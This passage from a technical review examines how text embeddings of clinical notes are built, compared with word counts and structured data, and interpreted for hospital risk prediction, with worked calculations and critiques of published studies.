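Pmax is the highest chunk score, Pmean is the average, n is the number of chunks and c is a constant. Huang and colleagues included the maximum because many chunks contain nothing relevant to the outcome and would pull an average down, and the mean because a single misleading chunk could decide the maximum. A long record is more likely to contain such a chunk, so the weight on the mean grows with n. They chose c = 2 using validation data and report that the rule did 3–8% better than the mean alone.

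If the woman's chunks score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, the maximum is 0.7, the mean is 0.4 and n/c is 2:

P = (0.7 + 0.4 × 2) / (1 + 2) = 1.5 / 3 = 0.50

Now double the number of chunks while keeping the same maximum and mean, for instance by adding four more with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Then n/c is 4:

P = (0.7 + 0.4 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 2.3 / 5 = 0.46

Length alone has lowered her score, and with more chunks it would approach the mean of 0.40. If the hospital flags patients at 0.48, the repetition has removed her from the list. Technical settings can also change the score. The overlapping windows turned four chunks into five, which would give 0.49 if the maximum and mean stayed the same. In real records they rarely would, because more chunks give more chances of a high maximum. The net effect of length therefore has to be measured, which developers could do by comparing scores with note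 counts.

Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues trained the chunk predictor by giving every chunk the label of its note, so if a patient died, a routine chunk about skin care counts as an example of death. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that taking the maximum and mean of the chunk scores may miss links across a long note. For example, the first chunk might mention kidney failure and the fourth a drug that is dangerous only for people with kidney failure. Neither chunk looks alarming by itself, and no rule that combines only their scores can detect the danger.

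### Frozen encoder or fine-tuning

Developers can freeze the encoder and train only a predictor on its vectors, or they can fine-tune the encoder on patients with known outcomes. A logistic regression on 768 numbers has 769 weights to fit, while BERT-Base has about 110 million. Cui and colleagues froze the encoder because they had few patients and feared overfitting. Ruan and colleagues froze theirs mainly to save computing time.

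Lyu and colleagues tested both approaches on the same notes. Their training set had 14,068 intensive care stays, 1,852 of which ended in death. They credit their ClinicalBERT to Huang and colleagues, but it started from BioBERT, a detail that fits Alsentzer and colleagues' model instead.

| Encoder | AUC, frozen | AUC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.649 | 0.829 |
| BioBERT | 0.664 | 0.843 |
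| ClinicalBERT (see text) | 0.731 | 0.851 |

Fine-tuning helped every encoder far more than clinical pretraining did. It also reduced ClinicalBERT's lead over BERT from 0.082 to 0.022, which suggests that the choice of encoder matters most when its weights are frozen. At the threshold the group used, the frozen models identified none of the deaths.

*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) also found a gap between the frozen and fine-tuned versions of a newer encoder, Clinical ModernBERT. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many of the flagged patients really have the outcome as the threshold changes, was 0.420 when frozen and 0.526 when fine-tuned. A convolutional network, an older and simpler design, scored 0.450 when trained directly on the notes. Fine-tuning is therefore probably worthwhile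 with a few thousand deaths to learn from, but it is much riskier with 58 cases of epilepsy, because a model with millions of adjustable weights can memorise the training patients.

The main drawback of fine-tuning is computing time. It requires repeated passes through the encoder and usually a separate copy of the encoder for every outcome. With a frozen encoder, a hospital can process each note once, store the vectors and fit a predictor for any number of outcomes in minutes.

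A frozen encoder is also easier to control. Zhang and colleagues chose one to examine bias in the embeddings, because fine-tuning would have changed what they were measuring. Fine-tuning lets the vectors adapt to the outcome, and so to any quirk of local record-keeping that predicts it. But a hospital that uses a commercial embedding service depends on a company that may replace the model, and vectors from the new version won't match the stored ones.

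The two approaches can also be combined. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder to predict death, then froze it and used it to produce a vector for each hour's notes. These vectors already contain information about outcomes, so test patients must be excluded from both the fine-tuning and the final training.

### Fewer dimensions

Cui and colleagues converted six paragraphs per patient into 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers, for 256 patients. With so many columns, some will match the outcome by chance, so they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and kept 16 components.

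PCA doesn't use the outcome, so the directions it keeps may not be the ones that help predict it. If half of the notes follow one template and half another, the first component may well mostly reflect the template, while a rare warning sign lies in a direction that PCA discards. The components must also be calculated from the training patients alone, because including the test patients gives the model information about them in advance. Cui and colleagues therefore recalculated the components within every fold.

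Reducing the vector to fewer numbers seems advisable when the next step uses decision trees. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that adding all 768 numbers directly to tabular data blurs the decision boundaries of tree models and raises false positives when the outcome is rare. A tree splits patients on one column at a time, and a few good columns such as age can get lost among hundreds of weak ones.

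### Joining the vector to structured data

The usual method is concatenation, which places the text vector and the structured values end to end in one row. Zhang and colleagues appended the patient's age and three standard scores of illness severity to each text vector. For the woman with pneumonia, this supplies information that her notes may state badly or omit.

Numbers are one reason to keep structured columns. An encoder splits "creatinine 2.4" into tokens like any other text, and its training doesn't guarantee that the vectors for 2.4 and 4.2 will reflect the difference in size. Cui and colleagues found that laboratory values, coma scores and scan findings worked best as columns, while surgical notes and medical history worked best as text. This split gave an AUC of 0.892, compared with 0.887 when they joined everything and 0.891 for structured data alone. The design principle is plausible,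 but differences this small are weak evidence for it.

Ruan and colleagues combine conclusions instead of vectors. Their system turns each source into three amounts of belief that add up to 1: the patient will die, the patient will survive, and don't know. Suppose the woman's notes give 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and her structured data give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies every pair of beliefs and discards the contradictory pairs, which here amount to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.32. It then divides what remains by 0.68:

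- die: (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.68 = 0.53
- survive: (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.68 = 0.34
- don't know: (0.3 × 0.3) / 0.68 = 0.13

Splitting the last amount equally gives a risk of about 0.60. The rule shows where the sources disagree, which concatenation hides. But it assumes the two sources are independent evidence, and physicians often write laboratory results into their notes. The system may then count the same abnormal value twice and become too confident.

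### Fitting the predictor

The last step is often a logistic regression, a small neural network or XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. All of a patient's chunks have to go together into either the training data or the test data, or the predictor may identify the patient instead of the disease.

If 13% of patients die, a model that predicts everyone will survive is right 87% of the time. Cui and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues therefore gave errors on the rarer outcome more weight during training. Weighting errors this way can make the scores inaccurate as probabilities. With weights that fully balance a 13% death rate, a patient whose true risk is 10% would get a score of about 43%. The AUC might hardly change, but unless the developers recalibrated the score, a doctor who read it as a probability would greatly overestimate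 the patient's risk.

### When all the vectors point the same way

The embedding vectors of unrelated documents can all point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. The cosine between any two is then close to 1, which makes cosine a poor measure of similarity. Anisotropy is easy to mistake for failure. Mikkelsen measured it in 13 configurations of 11 models, using 100 medical transcriptions, 100 published case reports and 100 synthetic notes. GPT-4o wrote 200 search queries for each collection, and each query had one correct document.

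The search score is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the correct document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place, and 0 below that. Mikkelsen also tested whitening, which shifts and rescales the vectors so that they vary about equally in every direction. The model listed as ClinicalBERT in the study has six layers, so it is neither of the two 2019 models, which each have 12.

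| Model | Trained for retrieval? | Average cosine | Search score | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | No | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| BioBERT | No | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| ClinicalBERT (six layers) | No | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| BGE-base | Yes | 0.65–0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| BioLORD | Yes | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

BERT-Base and BGE-base have the same architecture, which suggests that training for retrieval is the main cause of the large gap between them, although their training data differ too. Biomedical pretraining didn't prevent the problem. The average cosine doesn't fully predict the score. Phi-3-mini, a general decoder, had the highest average cosine (0.97) but still scored 0.52, more than BioBERT. The benefit of whitening is also uncertain, because Mikkelsen estimated each transformation from only 80 documents, and for several models a different technical setting turned a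 gain into a loss. The models ranked in largely the same order in larger collections of 400 and 500 documents.

The study did not test prediction, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that its finding carries over. Take two patients with the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so a search based on it would treat them as nearly identical. A logistic regression can separate them perfectly using the second number alone. More generally, adding a constant vector to every patient's embedding changes only the intercept that the regression needs, so a shared direction that distorts a cosine search can be harmless to a risk model.

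Experiments on general text support this. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) tested eight models on seven datasets, and whitening lowered classification accuracy in every case, by up to 11 points. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and Attieh, 2024) gives a theoretical explanation. A linear classifier works best when each class forms a cluster, but vectors spread evenly in all directions can't form clusters. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) also concludes that how evenly the vectors should be spread depends on the task.

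Cui and colleagues' results are the closest clinical comparison. Sounack and colleagues' encoder, trained only to predict hidden words, had an AUC of 0.888 for epilepsy, while the retrieval models MedCPT and BGE-M3 had 0.883 and 0.878. These differences are far smaller than the gap in Mikkelsen's search scores, though the sample is small and Cui and colleagues did not measure the cosines. The geometry could still matter in a system that looks up similar past patients by cosine, or when PCA keeps only a few dominant directions. For an ordinary risk model, a high average cosine is not good evidence that the embeddings lack useful information.

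## How much the vectors add to prediction

An embedding is worth computing only if it predicts better than what a hospital could use instead, such as a few structured values or counts of each word in the note. Results from published comparisons are mixed, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers compared the embedding with and whether they had enough patients to fine-tune the encoder.

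### NYUTron

In the most favourable large study, *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues built NYUTron, an encoder with BERT's design and 109 million weights. They pretrained it to predict hidden words in 7.25 million notes (4.1 billion words) from 387,144 patients at the four hospitals of NYU Langone Health in New York. They then fine-tuned it separately for each of five tasks, on notes from 55,791 to 413,845 patients, so the results apply to fine-tuned encoders, not frozen ones.

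For four of the tasks, the group also trained XGBoost on structured features from traditional risk models. The test notes came from a later period than the training notes.

| Task | Time of prediction | NYUTron's AUC | Features in the structured model | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge | 0.799 | The four items of the LACE score | 5.36% |
| Death in hospital | Admission | 0.949 | Items from two severity scores, such as age and mean heart rate | 7.43% |
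| Length of stay (four bands) | Admission | 0.787 | Part of an existing set called "Lisbon Portugal" | 12.3% |
| Initial denial of the insurance claim | Admission | 0.872 | Part of the claim form, such as age and insurer | 14.7% |
| Comorbidity index (four bands) | Admission | 0.894 | No comparison | – |

The structured models were weak baselines. LACE consists of the length of stay, whether the admission was urgent, a comorbidity index and the number of recent emergency visits. The comparison left out the laboratory values, prescriptions and years of diagnoses that a hospital's records also hold. The gains are good evidence that notes predict better than the short scores hospitals have traditionally used, but they don't measure what notes add to the full structured record. The size of the readmission gain is also slightly unclear, because the paper gives a different figure, 7.04%, in one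 place.

The group also gave six physicians the discharge summaries of 20 patients, 11 of whom had returned within 30 days. The median physician identified half of the returning patients, and NYUTron identified nine of the 11. NYUTron's false alarm rate was one in nine, the same as the physicians' median. With only 11 returning patients, each one changes recall by nine percentage points. The exercise suggests that the task is hard for people too, but it can't establish that the model is better than doctors.

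In a live test from January to April 2022, NYUTron scored discharge notes as physicians signed them. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 (11%) led to a readmission within 30 days. NYUTron flagged 2,692 of these, a recall of 82%, but only 21% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 13,100 discharges, or 45% of the total. A panel of physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions it had flagged and judged 27 of them preventable. If those 100 were typical, about one flag in 18 was for a preventable readmission.

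NYUTron's AUC was 0.841 on random held-out notes from the training period, 0.802 on notes from the months after it, and 0.787 in the live test. A conventional random split therefore overstated the live AUC by about 0.05. Staff did not act on the scores, so the trial measured accuracy, not benefit to patients. Jiang and colleagues say the ultimate test must be randomised trials of interventions that use the predictions.

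### Word counts and embeddings

The cheapest alternative to an embedding is to count words. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) is a common way to do this. Every word in the collection gets its own column, and its value for a note is

tf-idf(t, d) = n(t, d) × log(N / N(t))

where n(t, d) is how often term t appears in note d, N is the number of notes and N(t) is the number of notes that contain the term. Suppose a hospital has 30,000 notes. "Patient" appears in 29,000 of them and 12 times in one particular note, so its value there is 12 × log(30,000/29,000), or about 0.4. "Herniation", which in a head injury can mean that pressure has forced brain tissue out of place, appears in 300 notes and twice in this one. Its value is 2 × log(100), or about 9.2. The method ignores word order, so "no herniation" raises the same column as "herniation" unless the developers add columns for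 two-word phrases.

Huang and colleagues made an early comparison when they introduced their ClinicalBERT, testing it against a logistic regression on counts of the 5,000 most frequent words. Their cohort had 34,560 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III. With notes from the first one to two days, the AUC for readmission was 0.674 for ClinicalBERT and 0.648 for word counts. The standard deviation across runs was 0.03 to 0.04, so the improvement is small and uncertain.

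When the threshold was set so that 80% of the patients flagged from their discharge summaries were really readmitted, ClinicalBERT found 24% of the readmitted patients and word counts found 22%. Both figures varied by more than ten percentage points between runs. The 80% precision is also misleading as a guide to practice. Only 6.5% of admissions in the cohort led to a readmission, but the reported precision-recall scores are plausible only if readmissions made up about half of the test cases. At the 6.5% rate, the same recall and false-alarm rate would make about 22% of flags correct.

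A later study on the same database found that word counts predicted death better than embeddings. Mahbub, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission*, used first-day notes from 33,740 adults to predict death within six periods. They left out discharge summaries, which state whether the patient died. They compared TF-IDF word counts with FastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, and with PubMedBERT, a BERT-type encoder trained on biomedical articles. The table gives the AUC of a logistic regression on each set of features, with 5,000 terms for TF-IDF.

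| Death within | Deaths in the cohort | TF-IDF | FastText | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 502 | 0.864 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| 4 days | 1,197 | 0.829 | 0.771 | 0.770 |
| 7 to 30 days | 2,044 to 3,877 | about 0.82 | about 0.78 | about 0.77 |

PubMedBERT, the contextual model, predicted death less well than word counts (TF-IDF) at every horizon, and beyond two days it did no better than FastText. The two-day result is based on about 100 deaths in the test set, and the 30-day result on nearly 800. PubMedBERT may have done worse partly because some individual words predict the outcome well. "Unresponsive", "metastatic" and "herniation" were among the terms that most strongly predicted death, while "weaned" (usually from a ventilator) and "unremarkable" predicted survival. TF-IDF keeps each of these words in a separate column. Mahbub and colleagues kept PubMedBERT frozen and averaged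 its vectors over all the blocks and tokens of a patient's notes, which would dilute the effect of any single word.

PubMedBERT had also never been trained on clinical notes. Mahbub and colleagues chose it to avoid any overlap with the test notes. Their study therefore shows that a frozen biomedical encoder with simple averaging can predict less well than word counts, but it provides little evidence about fine-tuned clinical encoders.

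NYUTron, an encoder pretrained on clinical text and then fine-tuned, had an AUC for readmission 12.8% higher than that of TF-IDF with XGBoost. The pretraining and fine-tuning are likelier causes of this lead than the choice of XGBoost or the number of patients. The outcome may also contribute, because few single words indicate that a patient will be readmitted. XGBoost may have put TF-IDF at a disadvantage. In Mahbub and colleagues' two-day test, TF-IDF scored 0.864 with logistic regression and 0.841 with a similar tree-based method, but a difference of that size would explain only a small part of NYUTron's lead. The number of patients doesn't explain the lead, because NYUTron was ahead of TF-IDF at every training-set size tested.

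### Clinical models and general ones

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much the clinical pretraining mattered. They fine-tuned encoders trained only on web, book and biomedical text for the same readmission task, and the AUCs were 2.4% to 3.2% lower than NYUTron's. An encoder whose training text included notes from the University of Florida did as well as NYUTron (AUC 0.801 compared with 0.799). So clinical text helped, but it didn't have to come from the same hospital if there was enough local data for fine-tuning. NYUTron did better than the Florida encoder only when they were fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples.

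The amount and variety of the clinical text used for pretraining may matter more than its origin. On readmission from MIMIC-III discharge notes, NYUTron had an AUC of 0.670 after fine-tuning and Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT had 0.632, even though only ClinicalBERT had been pretrained on MIMIC.

A hospital can now also skip the embedding and ask a large general model for the patient's risk. This looked like a poor option in 2023, when *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* tested 12 models on three clinical tasks. Clinical models with 345 million weights clearly beat all attempts to prompt a general model with examples.

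More recent general models have done much better on public data. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 15 generative models with five BERT-type encoders. They fine-tuned the encoders on MIMIC-III notes from 8,750 patients to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours. The best encoder, GatorTron, had an AUC of 0.880. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.908 and GPT-5 scored 0.898 without any training on patients with known outcomes, even though GatorTron may have had an advantage because its pretraining text included MIMIC-III notes.

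However, the test set had only 200 patients, 20 of whom died. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.90 on that test set has a standard error of nearly 0.05, which is larger than the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GatorTron. Zhu and colleagues call the general models decisively better, but "decisively" is too strong for this result. They also report an AUC of 0.979 for classifying deaths from discharge summaries. They removed explicit words such as "expired", but, as they acknowledge, the summaries were written after the outcome, so the task is document classification rather than prediction.

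Results from New York suggest the opposite. Jiang and colleagues built a test from 668,331 real notes for their later model, Lang1. On four of the five tasks, neither general nor specialised models exceeded an AUC of 0.717 without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-weight version of Lang1 had AUCs 3.64% to 6.75% higher than fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size did. It also beat much larger general models that had not been fine-tuned.

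The two studies disagree most about readmission. Zhu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.876 for o3-mini-high, a general reasoning model, without training it for the task. Their figure again comes from 200 patients, and they counted a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission, which probably makes some cases easier to predict. They also used public notes from one hospital's database, whereas the Lang1 test used private notes. The studies agree more closely on death, the only task in the Lang1 test where untrained models did well. This fits the idea that signs of approaching death are easy to find in text. For readmission, the larger Lang1 test, from New York, deserves more weight, though the group that ran it also developed the winning model.

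### Structured records written out as text

Hegselmann and colleagues used descriptions of medical codes, not clinical notes, so their study tests how well general embedding models represent medical facts without the narrative, uncertainty and personal style found in notes. The version published in July 2026 uses a newer embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and its results replace those in the 2025 preprint.

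The first dataset, EHRSHOT, has 6,739 Stanford patients and 15 tasks, including predicting readmission, abnormal laboratory results and new diagnoses. The second has 387,464 people from UK Biobank, a research cohort of British volunteers, and its tasks are to predict who will die, enter hospital or develop one of 23 diseases within a year. All the embeddings went into a logistic regression, while the counts of codes and values went into boosted trees.

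| Features | Average AUC, Stanford | Average AUC, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 text embedding | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| CLMBR-T-Base (specialised code model) | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Counts of codes and values | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT | 0.705 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3 and CLMBR-T-Base together | 0.788 | – |

On Stanford patients, the general text model matched CLMBR-T-Base, which had the advantage of being trained on records from the same hospital system, but neither beat the counts. In UK Biobank, the text model did slightly better than CLMBR-T-Base, whose vocabulary covered only 16% of the British codes. When Hegselmann and colleagues limited the text model to those codes, its AUC fell to 0.743, so vocabulary accounts for about half of its lead. Counts did worst overall in UK Biobank, which the group attributes to the difficulty of training boosted trees on rare outcomes.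 For hospital admission, a more common outcome, counts did better than the text model (0.709 compared with 0.698).

The text embeddings also cost far more to compute. Encoding the Stanford data took six minutes with CLMBR-T-Base and almost 22 hours with Qwen3.

Text inputs can easily reveal the answer a model is supposed to predict. An early version of *Large Language Models are Powerful EHR Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) included the length of the patient's current stay in the text, even though one of the tasks was to predict a long stay. The researchers added a warning to the paper and reran the experiments. GTE-Qwen2-7B, the best embedding model at that stage, averaged 0.774 in the early version and 0.755 in a later one, though other changes may have contributed to the drop.

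### When the vectors help

The same early version shows how much the vectors' measured advantage depends on the model they are compared with. Its count-based model averaged only 0.719 on the Stanford tasks, five percentage points behind CLMBR-T-Base. For the published version, the group added more information to the count-based model, including numerical results and the time of each event. Its average rose to 0.777, slightly ahead of CLMBR-T-Base. NYUTron's advantage over LACE, which uses only four items, might likewise shrink against a model that uses the full structured record.

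Zhu and colleagues combined notes with structured data and did not see the large gains that notes show over short risk scores. For readmission, a model using only structured data had an AUC of 0.825, and the best combination had 0.822. For death, adding the notes raised the AUC from 0.943 to 0.956, but these notes were discharge summaries written after the event. The test set had 200 patients, too few for either difference to be reliable.

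The evidence is mixed on whether embeddings need large cohorts. With 100 or 1,000 training examples, NYUTron and the LACE model had similar AUCs. Between 10,000 and 392,336 examples, NYUTron's AUC rose by 2.15%, while that of LACE rose by 0.63%. On the Stanford tasks, however, text embeddings had their clearest advantage over counts when training data were scarce. With eight examples per class, they did significantly better on eight of the 15 tasks and worse on none. With 64 per class, they did better on one and worse on two.

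The two results are compatible, because LACE has four columns and the count model has very many. A model can use four well-chosen columns with data from few patients, but it needs many patients to learn which columns matter in a wide table of counts. Pretraining has already grouped related terms, which gives embeddings an advantage over the wide table but not necessarily over the four columns. Cui and colleagues' study of 256 patients with brain injuries fits this pattern, since text added almost nothing to the structured data.

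A frozen encoder also suits small cohorts better. With 128 examples per class, the frozen Qwen3 embedding averaged 0.733 on the Stanford tasks and its fine-tuned version 0.717, though Hegselmann and colleagues had limited computing power to search for the best settings. Fine-tuning was far better in Lyu and colleagues' study, which had 1,852 deaths to learn from. *Author Correction* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026) revised some of the comparisons between the frozen text embedding and CLMBR-T-Base, the other pretrained model. With eight examples per class, the text embedding was significantly better on four Stanford tasks and worse on one, so choosing between the two models matters much less than choosing between either one and raw counts.

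The benefit also varies with the outcome and the ward. An embedding probably adds less to predictions of death in intensive care than to predictions of readmission, because single words and structured values already predict those deaths well. But even for readmission, NYUTron's AUC ranged from 0.90 in neurology to 0.64 among cancer patients in internal medicine, and fine-tuning on notes from a different hospital lowered the AUC.

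For a cohort of a few hundred patients, such as the 147 in the Stanford prostate cancer comparison, the sensible starting point is a short list of well-chosen features, and a frozen embedding can then be tested as an addition. A hospital with tens of thousands of labelled notes can expect a fine-tuned clinical encoder to beat a simple risk score by several percentage points. The gain over a model that uses the whole structured record is likely to be smaller, and a hospital would have to measure it on its own patients from a later period.

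## Why the vectors are hard to interpret

A doctor who sees that a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 50% might want to know what the numbers in the patient's vector mean, which words in the notes raised the score, or whether the basis for the score is medically sound. These are separate questions. If software correctly identifies "chaplain" as the word that raised the score most, the doctor still doesn't know what the 212th number in the vector represents, or whether a chaplain's visit is a good reason to expect the patient to die.

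### Single coordinates have no fixed meaning

Suppose a patient's vector has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and a linear predictor gives them the weights w = (0.5, −0.2). The score is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 1.3.

Now rotate the vector and the weights by a quarter turn. The vector becomes (−1, 3) and the weights become (0.2, 0.5), so the score is −1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.3 again. The same holds for any rotation R in any number of dimensions, because RᵀR is the identity matrix:

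(Rw)ᵀ(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = wᵀh

The patient's first coordinate has changed from 3 to −1, but the prediction is the same, as it would be for every other patient. A developer couldn't determine which version is right, however much outcome data they had, so they can't use the predictions to determine what the first coordinate means.

Some training methods depend on the choice of axes. An L1 penalty adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the training loss, which pushes many weights to zero. In the example, the sizes add up to 0.7. A quarter turn swaps the weights and flips a sign, so the sum stays the same, but a rotation that puts all the weight on one axis reduces the sum to 0.54, its minimum, and so gives a smaller penalty. After that rotation, the patient's first coordinate is 2.41, which is just the score of 1.3 divided by 0.54, so it has no more clinical meaning than the score. Decision trees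 also depend on the axes, but they don't give the columns a meaning either.

Some operations inside BERT act on each coordinate separately, so the encoder's own axes are not completely arbitrary. However, there are far more clinical concepts than coordinates. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can encode more features than it has dimensions because only a few features are active in any one text. The features then have to share coordinates. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) likewise describe individual dimensions of clinical embeddings as typically mixing unrelated concepts.

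### How pooling hides the words

Averaging makes it impossible to work back from the vector to the words. The token vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2) have the average (2, 1), but so do (3, 3) and (1, −1), so the average alone isn't enough to tell which pair produced it. With 512 tokens, infinitely many sets of vectors have the same average.

Dimension reduction mixes the numbers in a vector further. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* applies truncated singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to averaged vectors of 768 numbers. Keeping more than 32 components added little, and keeping fewer than 16 began to lose useful information. Each component is a weighted sum of all 768 averages, so every word in the note has some influence on every component.

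A developer who keeps the token vectors and uses a linear predictor can calculate each token's exact share of the score, since w · v = (1/T) Σ w · hₜ. But by the last layer, the vector at each token's position also contains information from other words. In "no evidence of sepsis", the vector for "sepsis" probably reflects the "no" as well. To find out what each word contributed, the developer has to trace the prediction back through the encoder.

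### Attention weights

Attention weights may not explain a model's prediction, although the encoder already calculates them and they show how much each token draws on every other. Huang and colleagues used them to interpret their ClinicalBERT. They gave the fine-tuned model a sentence about a man with heart failure and sepsis and displayed one of its 144 attention mechanisms. Whichever token the query came from, the mechanism gave high weights to "acute" and "chronic". They took a high weight as a sign that the interaction between two tokens predicts readmission, and it is plausible that patients with chronic illness return more often. But they showed only one mechanism and one sentence, and they didn't report whether deleting "chronic" changed the predicted risk.

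An attention weight doesn't show the size of the value it multiplies or what later layers do with the result. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. The first contributes 0.08 and the second 0.40, so the second contributes five times as much with a quarter of the weight.

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace trained networks simpler than pretrained language models on several tasks, including finding diagnoses in MIMIC notes. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and very different weights could give almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected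 that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time, which is much easier than training a whole model that works with different weights. Their objection is reasonable, but anyone who offers attention weights as an explanation still has to show that they explain the prediction.

Attention does work well for at least one related task, tracing statements in clinical summaries to their source text. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) reported that, with the general model Qwen3-8B, this method had an F1 score of 92 on radiology reports, while the alternatives, such as asking the model to cite its own sources, mostly scored in the low 30s. However, a person can check a summary statement against its source passage, and a risk score based on 2,000 tokens has no such passage.

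### Gradients and Shapley values

Attribution methods give each token a share of the score. Integrated gradients starts from an uninformative input, such as a blank text, and moves towards the real note in small steps. At each step it measures how strongly the score responds to each token:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the blank one, F is the model's score and α runs from 0 to 1. The shares add up to the difference between the model's scores for the two inputs. Shapley values come from game theory. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that token is added, taken over every possible order of adding the tokens.

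A toy model shows how Shapley values and integrated gradients handle negation. Let c be 1 if a note contains "crackles" (abnormal lung sounds) and 0 otherwise, let n be the same for "no", and let the risk score be F = c(1 − n). The phrase "no crackles" then scores 0, the same as a blank note. If "crackles" is added to the blank note first, it raises the score by 1 and "no" then lowers it by 1. If "no" is added first, neither word changes the score. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of +0.5 for "crackles" and −0.5 for "no", and integrated gradients gives the same result. These values are correct, but a list of the words that raised the risk would include "crackles" for a patient whose lungs sound normal.

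Lyu and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a ClinicalBERT model they had fine-tuned to predict death in hospital. A clinician then sorted the highest-ranked tokens from the test notes into three groups. The clinically meaningful group began with "pain", "pulmonary", "respiratory" and "vent", and also included "mental" and "commands", which describe mental status. Another group contained headings and common words, such as "diagnosis", "impression", "year" and "old".

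The last group was mostly fragments with unclear meanings. The highest-ranked was "tub", which the tokenizer produces when it splits "extubated" (breathing tube removed). The same fragment could come from "intubated", which means nearly the opposite. Whole words were also ambiguous. For example, "care" might come from the heading "plan of care" or from "withdrawal of care".

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the problem with negation and give crackles as an example. They probably made it worse when they filtered the list to make it easier to read, because they removed all numbers and all tokens of one or two characters, which would include "no".

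They calculated Shapley values only for the 17 structured variables. The total Glasgow Coma Scale score ranked first and the fraction of inspired oxygen second. These results are much easier to read because each variable has a name. They are also easier to compute, because 17 variables have 131,072 possible subsets, while 512 tokens have about 10¹⁵⁴, so for text the software can only sample subsets.

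### Whether an explanation is faithful

The clinician in that study judged whether the words looked relevant. Researchers call this plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation describes what the model did. An explanation can be plausible and still be wrong about the model. If the model relies on a heading, for example, a faithful explanation may look absurd.

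*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), a study of classifiers for cancer reports, uses two common measures of faithfulness. Sufficiency is how well the highlighted words alone reproduce the prediction from the full report. Comprehensiveness is how completely the highlighted words cover what is relevant to the prediction, and researchers usually measure it by deleting those words and seeing how much the prediction changes. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.80 from a full note, 0.75 from the highlighted words alone, and 0.30 from the note without them. The small gap of 0.05 and the large drop of 0.50 both suggest that the model relied on those words.

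In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) ran a deletion test on LIME, another popular method. LIME makes many copies of a note with random words deleted, records the classifier's prediction for each copy, and fits a small linear model to estimate each word's effect. The researchers fine-tuned a ModernBERT encoder on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether the stay was longer than the median.

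For 20 test notes, the researchers deleted LIME's ten highest-ranked tokens one at a time. The first one or two deletions usually lowered the model's confidence sharply, and by much more than deleting random tokens did. After three or four, further deletions made little difference. LIME therefore found words that mattered to the model, but most of its top ten had little effect, and a doctor who read the whole list would overestimate the importance of those words.

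Many of the 200 tokens in these lists were not medical. The most frequent included "no", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores. Miok and colleagues treat this as a weakness of LIME, but it may partly be a weakness of the model. MIMIC-IV replaces identifying details with underscores, and a model trained on 467 notes could well have learned to rely on them. Readers can't tell from a list of top words whether the explanation is wrong or whether it accurately describes a bad model.

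Miok and colleagues also made 500 damaged versions of an invented note about a woman with chest pain. The model gave 86 of them (17%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that were close to nonsense. This matters because LIME bases its estimates on such fragments, which are unlike anything in the training data. But the 17% is hard to judge because they don't report the probability for the undamaged note. The model was also trained only on kidney-stone patients, so even the undamaged chest-pain note was unfamiliar. They also warn that LIME's random sampling can produce different explanations on different runs, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

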